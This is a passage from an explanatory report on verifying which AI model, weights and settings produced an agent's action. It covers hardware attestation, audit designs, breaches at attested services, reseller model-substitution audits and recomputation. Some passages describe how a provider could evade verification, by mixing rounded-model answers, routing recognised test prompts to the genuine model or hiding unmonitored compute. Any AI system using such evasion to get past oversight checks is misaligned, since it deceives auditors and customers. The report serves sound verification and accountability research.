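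The protection slows the model only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the slowdown from the encrypted link is under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

### Adding the weights and the answer

Start-up measurements may cover the software but not the weights, which the software can load afterwards. Sokolov notes that not all deployments measure the model. To cover the weights as well, the software inside the TEE has to hash them as it loads them and put the hash into a signed report.

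Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that does this for individual answers. Each report covers hashes of:

- the weights
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads
- the question
- the answer

The report also includes the GPU's evidence and a challenge from whoever requested the answer. In a longer conversation, the system adds a hash of the whole history, which would no longer match if someone later removed an exchange. This would be valuable for agents, because their actions can depend on earlier text, as AISI's experiments with edited summaries showed.

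The researchers tested the system on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For a single prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, it increased the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. Hashing took 27 seconds, and the chips produced their evidence in less than a second. For a session of 50 prompts, the total time rose from 227 to 256 seconds, or 13%. Hashing again took about 28 seconds, so nearly all of that time must have been spent hashing the 15 GB of weights.

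At that speed, hashing a 500 GB model would take about 15 minutes, too long to repeat for each answer. Bodea and colleagues instead hash the model when an application first uses it, keep the hash in protected memory and reuse it in later reports.

The system built by Chantasantitam and colleagues can also round a model's weights inside the TEE and issue a report linking the hash of the original to the hash of the rounded copy. An investigator could then trace an answer to the rounded copy and from there to the original. The receipts described in the previous section can't do this, because they identify only the files on disk.

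### Why a report from start-up is weaker evidence

Suppose the provider has a valid report from 9:00 on Monday, when the server started, and the agent paid the fraudster at 14:02 on Tuesday. If the approved software can load new weights or accept a new system prompt, the provider may have changed either before the payment. The request may also have gone to a different server, as some Claude requests did in August 2025.

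Binding the report to the action avoids both problems. The software hashes the request and the answer and puts the hashes into the report's free field before the chip signs it. If anyone later changes a word of the payment order, its hash no longer matches the one in the report.

Generating a new hardware report for every action is slow if an agent performs many actions a second. Bicakci's grant-scoring design avoids this by having the TEE create a signing key when it starts. The hardware's report certifies the key, which then signs each result. The key never leaves the TEE, so a valid signature shows that the result came from the software identified in the report. The report also covers the weights, scoring rules and prompt template that the TEE loaded, but the hardware doesn't check each answer, so a result is convincing only if someone independent has inspected the software.

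### Attestable Audits

A provider could pass a safety test with one model and serve customers another. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for customers to detect this. Their design, published in June 2025, involves four parties:

- The provider owns the weights and wants to keep them secret.
- The auditor has test questions and wants to hide them from the provider, which could otherwise prepare the model for them.
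- The regulator agrees the test with the auditor.
- The user wants to know that the model giving the answers is the one that took the test.

All four have to trust the company that makes the TEE. The design has six security goals:

1. Model verifiability: the signed report includes hashes of the weights and code.
2. Audit verifiability: each result belongs to an approved version of the test.
3. Confidentiality: the weights and the test questions stay secret.
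4. Transparency: hashes of the software, model and test are public, and outsiders can check how the software was built.
5. Statelessness: nothing from one user's session remains for the next.
6. Output verifiability: the user can check that an answer came from the audited model.

The sixth goal matters most after an incident, because the other five could all be met for a model that did not produce the disputed answer.

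The procedure has three steps. In the optional first step, a TEE rounds the weights to make the model smaller and publishes a report linking the smaller model to the original.

In the audit, which comes next, the provider and the auditor each check the TEE's report, then encrypt their material so that only this TEE can decrypt it. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a transparency log, together with hashes of the model and the test.

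In the last step, a trusted execution environment (TEE) loads the model for users and stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a report that links the model, its audit score, the prompt and the answer.

The prototype ran a rounded version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a GPU. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared it with ordinary machines:

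| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | No TEE, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

A token is a word or part of a word. At these speeds, a 300-token answer takes 2 minutes 43 seconds in the TEE and 1.5 seconds on the GPU.

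The TEE's price per token is about 48 times the GPU's. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the ordinary four-core machine. Most of the slowness comes from the lack of a GPU, since the TEE ran only 10% slower than the same number of cores without one. The researchers expected a version with a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. Later measurements on protected GPUs suggest that this estimate was too high, although they leave out the audit's overhead.

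The optional rounding step raises a more serious problem, because it lets a provider audit the rounded model and then deploy the original on the grounds that the two are close enough. The report proves that the rounded model came from the original, but not that they behave alike. In the researchers' test, the rounded model in the TEE scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the unrounded one on the GPU, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. A regulator concerned about a rare, dangerous behaviour would have good reason to insist on an audit of the exact weights in use.

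Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the method in court after an accident to prove that the model driving at the time had passed its audit. This would be stronger evidence than the manufacturer-defined software number in a UN recorder. The court would still need the recorder to find out whether the model or a person was driving.

### Certificates for each answer

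*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes an "inference provenance certificate" for companies that run models on their own computers. It records the time, hashes of the question, answer and weights, the device, the degree of rounding and the version of the software that runs the model. The computer's security chip signs the record, and each certificate contains a hash of the one before.

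An auditor or court would make five checks:

1. The chip's certificate leads back to its manufacturer.
2. The signature is valid.
3. The start-up measurements match an approved system.
4. The hash of the weights matches the one the model's vendor published.
5. The hash of the disputed answer matches the one in the certificate.

The third check matters most because the chip signs any record the software sends it. Dishonest software could get a false record signed, and only the start-up measurements would reveal it. The design doesn't specify an outside source for the time. It also has no prototype, and pending patent applications cover several parts of the wider system that Vinjam and Narukulla describe.

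Recording the degree of rounding improves on a hash of the original files. But if the wholesaler's agent ran on such a computer, the certificate would not show which tools the agent had or whether anyone approved the payment.

### Attesting settings and filters

Camargo, who proved that outputs alone cannot show which AI was running, argues that attestation should cover everything between the weights and the user. The proposed report is:

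R = Sign(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

Here H is a hash, θ the weights, I the rules that alter or filter the model's output, S the sampling settings, C the code that serves the model, and t the time. Camargo also sketches a fuller list for future standards, which adds hashes of the system prompt, any material retrieved for the model, and any changes made to the model's internal signals as it runs.

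Such a list would have helped in May 2025, when someone changed Grok's system prompt but not its weights. The prompt's hash would have changed while the weights' hash stayed the same, so investigators would have known where to look. They would still have needed the text of the prompt to learn what instructions it contained. Camargo suggests that authorised auditors could see the contents while the public sees only the hashes.

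Camargo would also have the provider sign every change to these rules and record it in a log, because the same model can behave differently on different dates. The proposal is purely conceptual. No one has shown how much work it would take to keep the list accurate at a large provider, which may change its filters often and run many versions at once.

### Evidence for agents

Bodea and colleagues' system, Omega, comes closest to covering what an agent does. It runs agents at a low privilege level inside a TEE, without direct network access. Every tool call has to pass through a more privileged program, which checks it against a written policy, blocks it if forbidden, and records the decision. A policy can, for example, let an agent fetch market data and contact one named colleague, and nothing else. The agent therefore cannot access the log or use a tool without leaving an entry.

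With Omega, the user checks the processor, GPU and basic software once, at the start. After each task, the user gets a shorter report covering the model, any added weights, the agent's policy, the user's own policy, the input and the result. Bodea and colleagues chose this design because starting a separate protected machine for each agent takes about 18 seconds.

For the wholesaler, the policy would show whether the agent was allowed to make payments at all, which is part of the autonomy mode. But a policy that allows payments after approval does not prove that anyone approved them.

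Sokolov's evidence package does record who or what authorised an action. To link this record to attestation, the software hashes the action's outcome with a fresh nonce and includes the hash in the chip's signed report. Sokolov then gives separate verdicts on the action (authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate) and on the machine's evidence (attested, contested or expired).

The small experiment in the previous section covered only three of the nine combinations, all with an authorised action, and used a simple script as the verifier.

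Sokolov adds that the link between an action and a machine holds even when the model chooses its words partly at random. But the randomness prevents anyone from checking the answer by running the model again. To make that possible, the report would have to include the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator, and the second run would need the same numerical software.

### What each design covers

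In this table, "partly" under time means the evidence uses the machine's own clock or shows only that it was fresh. Under completeness, it means some later deletions would be detectable, but an action that nobody recorded might go undetected. The table leaves out settings built into the measured software, since the software's hash covers those in any of the designs.

| | Weights | System prompt | Sampling | Filters | Tools | Autonomy mode | Time | Completeness |
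|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Bodea and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Bicakci | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Vinjam and Narukulla | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
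| Camargo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Sokolov | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The designs marked "partly" for the system prompt cover it only if the software sends it as part of the question. Bicakci's design records how it cleaned the input but has no field for output filters. Sokolov's design covers the weights only if the operator has the machine measure them.

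Camargo's proposal covers settings best but does not record an agent's actions. The proposals by Bodea and colleagues and by Sokolov record actions but not filters or sampling. None of the seven proposals would show both that the safety filters were on and that a person approved the payment. After AISI's test in July 2026, an investigator would first have wanted to know whether the filters were on, but in the wholesaler's case the approval matters more.

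Even a "yes" in every column would not settle the main argument in many disputes. A court could learn exactly which weights produced the order for the £40,000 payment and still have to decide whether the provider should have sold them for that purpose.

### A customer's check and a regulator's question

Cohere's service is typical of attestation products. The customer's software checks the server's evidence before sending anything and does not connect if the check fails. It then encrypts the request with the TEE's public key. The matching private key exists only inside the attested TEE, so neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read the request. The customer wants to keep its data private and doesn't need to convince anyone else that the server is genuine.

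A regulator or court arrives months later and can't send a nonce to a machine as it was in the past. It has to rely on what somebody saved. Cohere's service has two methods of verification, which are about equally useful to a cautious customer but not to a court:

- On servers with AMD processors, the customer's own program checks the processor's evidence and signs the result. The documentation describes this as a record of the program's own appraisal, not a credential from a third party.
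- On servers with Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and signs a token, which the customer's program then verifies.

If the wholesaler sued its provider, a token from Intel would carry more weight than the wholesaler's record of its own check. With AMD processors, the wholesaler would do better to keep the raw evidence, so that an independent expert could repeat the check.

Cohere also sends a certificate with every response, which ties the check more closely to the individual action. Its documentation lists the policy, processor, GPU and software as covered by the certificate, but does not mention the request or the answer. A certificate without those would show that a properly configured server was available when the payment order arrived, but the provider could still argue that the order came from somewhere else.

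Some research designs are meant to produce evidence that can be verified later. Chantasantitam and colleagues separate the person who requests the evidence from the person who eventually verifies it, so a wholesaler could collect a report and give it to a court months later. Bicakci designed the grant-scoring record for an appeals board and has an outside authority date it, so the board can check that it predates the dispute.

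The court would also need the reference measurements expected on that Tuesday, the chip maker's certificates and the text of the payment order. If the provider had since updated its software and discarded the old reference measurements, the report's signature could still be valid, but nobody could tell which software the report described.

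## How far can hardware attestation be trusted, and who uses it?

Attestation is strong evidence of what software a server is running if the company operating the server can change only its software, but much weaker evidence if the company can also physically open it. As of late 2026, a few companies run AI services with attestation and OpenAI has begun testing such a service, but most people who use the leading models still cannot check what software is answering them.

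### What a verifier takes on trust

Suppose the wholesaler shows a court a signed report that approved software produced the payment order. The court can rely on it only if:

- the chip maker designed the chip properly and has not helped anyone cheat
- the chip's secret keys have stayed secret
- the expected measurements belong to software that does what its provider describes
- nobody has physically interfered with the machine

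A few companies, chiefly Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, design the chips, create the keys and certify them. Anyone who obtained a key, or could certify a new one, could sign a valid report about software that never ran, even without the chip. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) calls this the hardest part of the hardware to accept. Gloria Z wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, and it does not necessarily reflect MIRI's view.

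Attestation is more trustworthy when the chip maker and the server's operator are separate companies, since they would have to collude to deceive a customer. But cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, according to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security hardware. A provider that designed the chip, ran the data centre and sold the model would be vouching for itself at every step.

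The customer must also trust whoever supplies the expected measurements. In Cohere's service, the customer's software compares the server's measurements with approved values that Cohere publishes in signed releases. For the graphics chip, NVIDIA supplies the hardware, the expected values and the service that compares them. On AMD servers, the customer's software also checks that each of Cohere's releases appears in a public log, so Cohere could not easily give one customer a secret version. The Trusted Computing Group points out that software can appear in such a log without anyone having inspected it.

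A measurement can also omit something important. The security company Trail of Bits heavily emphasized this problem in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, according to Gloria Z. Start-up options and feature switches can change what a program does without changing its code. If the switch for a safety filter isn't measured, the report is the same whether the filter is on or off.

### Two breaches in November 2026

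*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes security failures at two small companies that sell attested AI services. At Phala, the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the protection was not in use. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but an attacker exploited a flaw in the approved software to run malicious code inside the protected machine.

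The second case is more difficult for a court because the start-up measurements could have matched the approved values while an intruder was interfering with the answers.

Publishing the code lets outsiders look for flaws, but somebody still has to pay for the work. Volunteers who reviewed NEAR AI's software noticed part of the weakness in August but missed the steps the attacker later used. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this kind of software, in 2025, and it covered a component that both companies share.

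### When the suspect owns the server

Someone with physical access to a server may be able to extract the keys that its attestation depends on. Gloria Z expects this to be relatively easy for a government trying to evade a treaty. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide to security products, repeats a custody company's overstated claim that secure enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

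Chip makers originally designed this hardware to stop software attacks, especially by administrators who control a server's operating system. They largely left physical security to the data centre, so *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists the cloud company among those a user has to trust. Relying on the data centre is sensible if the danger is a thief or a curious employee, because cameras and locked cages deter both. It gives little protection against the data centre's owner, who controls the cameras and cages.

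The wholesaler's position therefore depends on who owns the data centre. If the provider rents its servers from a cloud company, the provider's staff normally can't physically access them, and the cloud company has little to gain from helping to hide a £40,000 mistake. If the provider owns the data centre, the court has to ask whether stealing a signing key would have been worth the trouble. It probably wouldn't have been for one payment, but a stolen key can sign any number of false reports, so a provider facing thousands of claims would have a much stronger motive.

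If the wholesaler's insurer had received a hash of the genuine report on the day of the payment, the hash would expose a different report that the provider signed months later with an extracted key. To deceive the court, the provider would have had to prepare before the payment, without knowing there would be a dispute.

Attackers without physical access can sometimes use software on the same machine to infer protected data from the processor's timing or other side effects. Chip makers can fix many such flaws with updates, but some arise from features that can't be removed without slowing the chip. Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat machines on the old version as insecure as soon as a fix is available. That is stricter than the rule for tachographs, whose owners can have up to two years to install a compulsory security update. Gloria Z's approach also requires an attestation report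 to state the version of the chip's own software, so that a court can tell whether a known flaw applied on the day.

### Can inspections and better chips close the gap?

Gloria Z nevertheless favours trusted execution environments (TEEs). Companies already build them because customers will pay for privacy, so regulators could reuse the existing hardware and checks. An auditor could confirm that a service applies its safety filters and keeps its logs without reading anyone's conversations.

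In this view, bugs and incomplete measurements are hard problems with known remedies, mostly years of testing and repair. Chip designs that outsiders can inspect are also possible, but companies have to be willing to pay for them. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Inspectors could also visit factories, although that would shift part of the trust to the inspectors.

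Keys are a harder problem. Several parties could each hold one, so that no chip maker could forge a report alone. Another idea is to derive a chip's identity from tiny random manufacturing differences instead of a key the maker installs. Gloria Z considers chip makers' control of keys the biggest open question.

There is also no settled way to prove that a data centre has declared all its work. An operator can run an attested virtual machine and start a second one beside it with another model or no monitoring. The first machine's report does not cover the second. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the operator hides 1% of the capacity. The hidden part performs 10^17 operations a second, so it takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^24 operations, a strict limit in a treaty MIRI has proposed.

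Inspectors might notice hidden work on that scale by measuring the building's electricity use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and running one. This would not work for a disputed payment, because the agent may need only seconds on a few chips to write the order, and an electricity meter would not distinguish those seconds from the rest of the day.

Physical checks should work best against an ordinary company. If its servers were sealed, an outsider had recorded the seal numbers, and it expected unannounced visits, the company would run a serious risk by opening a server. A government could also put pressure on the inspectors and the chip maker. Ansari rates attestation as only partly effective against a state that runs its own AI, and rates none of the 20 measures in the survey higher.

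Ansari also rates attestation as adequate against an operator of medium capability but not against one of low capability. This is hard to explain, since a check that stops a more capable operator should also stop a less capable one. The ratings are best read as one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 measures for readiness and agreed with Ansari on five.

### Who offers it in late 2026

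Gloria Z. writes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run private AI services on this kind of hardware. Apple publishes the software images for its servers, so researchers can examine the code that a measurement refers to. Users still have to trust the chip maker and other parties. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* concludes that users cannot fully verify any of these services.

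Businesses can also rent the hardware and run a model themselves. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud documents protected virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 chips. A wholesaler with its own technical staff could run an openly available model this way and keep the attestation evidence.

That option isn't available for the leading commercial models. Ansari examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 22, 2026, and found that none let customers of its model service verify that an answer came from a TEE. Google and Amazon rented out machines that supported this check but did not offer it for the models they hosted. Because the technology was available, Ansari attributes the gap to the companies' product decisions.

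Those decisions have begun to change:

- **July:** *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, were working on protected AI services.
- **September 16:** Cohere launched its encrypted service. It planned to open all the software that serves the model to independent auditors, according to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*.
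- **November 25:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of business customers was testing Private Inference, which runs models on attested hardware.

Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI's service was an early test version with no general release date, and that OpenAI was still adding the hardware for a wider launch. Ansari's finding is therefore slightly out of date for OpenAI, but it still describes what nearly all of the company's customers get.

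Privacy products may also change who holds the evidence after an incident. OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* describes a companion system, also in early tests, that automatically checks for misuse and keeps content in encrypted storage that the customer controls. OpenAI sees only the type and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. Anthropic announced a scheme in September that stores the data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

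With either system, the wholesaler would no longer depend on its provider to hand over the text of the agent's instructions. But the provider would then depend on the wholesaler, which could delete text showing that its own employee was at fault. Storing a hash of the text with a third party would at least make an altered copy detectable.

### Could a law require it within three years?

Ansari classes attestation of AI services as "near-term" and thinks companies could comply with a mandate in two to three years. This estimate is rough, because Ansari defines the whole near-term category as "roughly 2 to 3 years" and doesn't draw the figure from any company's schedule. Counted from the survey's date of September 2026, it means late 2028 to late 2029. The EU's logging duties could start earlier, in December 2027.

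There is good evidence that the basic engineering is feasible. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a working open-source system on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 that checks both chips and keeps verifiable logs of its software. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the system's own steps added less than 10% to the graphics chip time per request. Cohere has put a service on sale, and OpenAI started customer tests six months after the date of Ansari's evidence.

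*AI Security Priorities* describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, and finds no common standard for attesting different makers' chips. Without one, a regulator would need separate tools and expertise for each combination of chips.

Two proposals could help. In August, OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells this kind of protection, announced TRACE, an open standard for evidence from running AI systems, with AMD and Intel among its collaborators. In September, it proposed a second standard that would let a model's weights run only on approved hardware. The public demonstration of the second standard used made-up evidence instead of evidence from real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

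Two to three years is a plausible estimate if the law requires only that large providers let customers check a server before using it. It looks optimistic if the law also covers small providers and older equipment, or requires an independent audit of every software version. The breaches at Phala and NEAR AI suggest the audits would matter most.

A court needs more than a check before use, such as a certificate that ties each answer to its question, the model's weights and the machine. Ansari estimates that such certificates are five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. That may be too pessimistic, because research prototypes already produce them and Phala advertises, on its *Private Inference* page, a signed receipt with every response that includes a hash of the response. But Phala's description does not mention a hash of the weights, and its breach shows that a company can sell receipts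 before its service is secure.

### Machines outside the scheme

An attestation mandate would cover only hardware that supports attestation. NVIDIA documents the feature for its H100 and newer B200 chips, and older chips can't gain it through a software update. Lawmakers could exempt old equipment, as the EU did when it let trucks that stay in one country keep their older tachographs. But AI companies could then move the work they least wanted to explain onto the exempt machines.

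People can also run openly available models on their own computers, with no provider to produce a report. Ansari adds that some networks split a single request among strangers' computers in different countries. If 20 computers each handle part of an answer and one cannot attest, nobody can prove what it did with its part.

Large providers also use many machines, but theirs are easier to cover with attestation because the servers are meant to be alike. Cohere sends encrypted requests only to servers that pass the same checks. A similar rule might have stopped Anthropic's misrouted requests in August 2025 if the measurement had covered the context window setting and the approved list had excluded the wrong value.

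Even when all the hardware is new, an agent's attestation report may not cover the model it uses. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs the agent program OpenClaw inside an Amazon TEE while the program sends its prompts to Claude over the internet. The report covers the agent's software but not Claude, which runs on other machines. If the wholesaler's agent worked this way, the court could establish which program sent the payment order but would need separate evidence from the model's provider to learn which weights generated it.

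The approval may come from yet another machine. If an employee approves payments on an office laptop, an attested server can show that it received an approval at 14:01, but not who was using the laptop.

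## Can a claim about the model be checked without trusted hardware?

Outsiders can cheaply test whether an AI service currently behaves like the model it advertises, but these tests cannot show what produced a particular answer months ago. For that, someone has to rerun the stored request, produce a mathematical proof, or inspect the company's systems on site. Unlike attestation, none of these methods depends on a chip maker's secret keys, but all except the outside tests need the provider's help.

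### Comparing two samples of answers

Many customers reach the leading models through resellers, which pass requests to the provider and return the answers. A reseller can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. To catch this, an auditor collects answers from the reseller and from a trusted copy of the advertised model, then tests whether the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

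Suppose the auditor asks both for a random number from 1 to 10, fifty times each. Language models have habits, and the trusted copy picks 7 thirty times, while the service picks it fifteen times. That makes 45 sevens in 100 answers, so if both were the same model, the auditor would expect about 22.5 sevens and 27.5 other numbers from each. The standard test squares each gap between the actual and expected counts, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

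7.5²/22.5 + 7.5²/22.5 + 7.5²/27.5 + 7.5²/27.5 ≈ 9.1

Chance alone would produce a total this large about three times in a thousand, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the service behaves differently from the trusted copy.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied the idea to longer texts. They measured how similar two answers are by counting the positions where both have the same token. They then added together the average similarities within each sample and subtracted twice the average similarity between the samples. If both samples come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.

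With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as rounded weights. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Some providers may have rounded the weights, and others may have implemented a sampling setting incorrectly.

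A provider that wants to cheat can make the test much less effective. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a rounded model with answers from the original. When the rounded model supplied 20% of the answers, Gao's test did no better than chance. They also trained text classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its rounded copy, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model.

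### What the 2026 audits found

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. The study audited eight models at each of three resellers, and in 11 of the 24 cases the answers matched the wrong model. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

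The model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash passed an identity test at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off its reasoning. If so, the resellers were running the genuine weights with a wrong setting, which an identity test would not detect.

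They also tested their methods on services they had set up with known models. Their main method missed 5% of substitutions, and Gao's test missed 18.67%.

A later audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of two more recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with factual questions that the genuine models answer correctly and cheaper ones tend to get wrong. It flagged seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price and two of the ten that did not. With so few resellers, chance could explain the difference.

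Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven gained or lost a flag. A test from early November may therefore be poor evidence about a payment made later that month.

They also checked whether the resellers respected limits on tools. Four returned tool calls when the request had switched tools off, but none did so in the second round. In a dispute over an agent, this could matter more than the model's identity, because software that carried out such a call would take an action the customer had forbidden. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. They may have added hidden instructions or counted tokens differently, and a customer can't tell which.

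*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a test for a single setting, reasoning effort. The auditor sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort the customer paid for and once at a lower effort, and scores both answers. If the reseller treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to score higher, so the probability that the paid-for effort wins seven times in a row, excluding ties, is (1/2)^7, or about 0.8%.

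The auditor keeps score with imaginary bets, starting with one unit of money. Each time, the auditor bets a fraction f of the current total on the paid answer, so a win multiplies the total by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If the reseller is cheating, these bets make no money on average, so a large total is evidence that the reseller delivered the extra effort. The auditor can stop as soon as the total is large enough, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a reseller that is cheating.

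The cheapest audit took 14 requests and cost about a tenth of a cent. Six of seven commercial resellers failed for at least one model. Some had lowered the reasoning effort, while others had raised it on requests for little or no reasoning, which lets a reseller charge for more tokens. The method could not certify seven of the 27 models the researchers first tried it on, so a failed audit does not always prove cheating.

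### False alarms and missed substitutions

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a test that works much like the random-number example above. It asks five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced, and the test clearly separated nearly all pairs among 16 current models.

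But the test also raised alarms when only the settings had changed. For some models, minor changes such as adding a neutral system prompt or slightly adjusting the degree of randomness triggered frequent alarms. An alarm therefore shows that something differs from the reference, but not whether it is the weights. This illustrates Camargo's proof that outputs alone cannot separate a model from the software around it.

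*AgentProv* (2026) deals with the same problem for agents by comparing which tool the model chooses in a given situation. Small changes to a prompt alter a model's wording far more often than they alter its choice of tool. The method distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tested.

Model substitutions that affect only some requests are harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely that copy would be to produce each answer. Because honest services use different degrees of randomness, the test first finds the degree that best fits the whole batch of answers, then counts the answers that are still unusually unlikely.

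With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching a service that replaced 10% of its answers in 13 of 16 experiments. It falsely flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. In one experiment, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings. The test never caught the substitution when 10% of answers were replaced, and caught it only 7% of the time when 25% were replaced. Investigators often need to tell one release from the next. The method also requires a copy of the weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT.

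Accidental faults can affect an even smaller share of requests. Anthropic's routing bug began at a rate of 0.8%, so a sample of 200 requests at that point would have contained fewer than two misrouted ones on average.

Even a better test would measure the service in general, not the one answer in dispute. If the wholesaler proved that its provider had replaced 10% of answers on the day of the fraud, the provider could reply that the payment order still had a 90% chance of coming from the right model. If the wholesaler started testing only after discovering the fraud, it would learn how the service behaves now, which may differ from how it behaved that day.

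Output tests are still valuable to regulators and careful customers, who can run them without permission. A wholesaler that ran the five-question test every day at the highest quoted price would spend about $17.50 a year and have a dated record of how the service behaved. That record would probably reveal a switch to another model for all requests, but not one made only for requests that did not look like tests.

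### Running the request again

An investigator who has the complete input from 14:02 can give it to the model the provider names and check whether the model produces the same payment order. This tests the disputed action itself, but the same weights can give different answers to the same input, which makes the check harder.

One reason the same prompt can produce different outputs is that a model usually picks each token partly at random, by design, according to the probabilities it has calculated. The provider can make these choices repeatable by recording the seed, the number that determines their sequence.

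The other cause is rounding. Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

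A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which it adds numbers, which can change the results slightly. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Cai and colleagues turned off random token selection and sent 100 questions to several commercial services. The answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

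Engineers can remove this variation, as Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). With random choice switched off, they sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds, though they had not yet fully optimised the code.

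### The dispute over requiring it everywhere

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes recomputation as a way for rival states to check each other's data centres. Devices on the network cables would record what goes in and out. Inspectors would then repeat some of the work on computers that each side supplies and trusts, and compare the results.

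Critics object that requiring exact matches would be a burden on a large fleet. Two runs match exactly only if every component behaves repeatably, including the mathematical libraries, the compiler and the chip maker's closed software. An update to any of them could break the match without warning. A company would have to freeze its software or keep testing it indefinitely, and it might move its work to machines outside the scheme.

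Defenders reply that running a model under fixed conditions already normally gives repeatable results. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose code for its V4 model gives the same result however many requests it processes together. One critic accepted this for running models but not for training them, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. That objection doesn't affect disputes over an agent's action, which involve only running a model. But the provider would still have to keep the old software, and perhaps the same type of chip, for as long as someone might demand a rerun.

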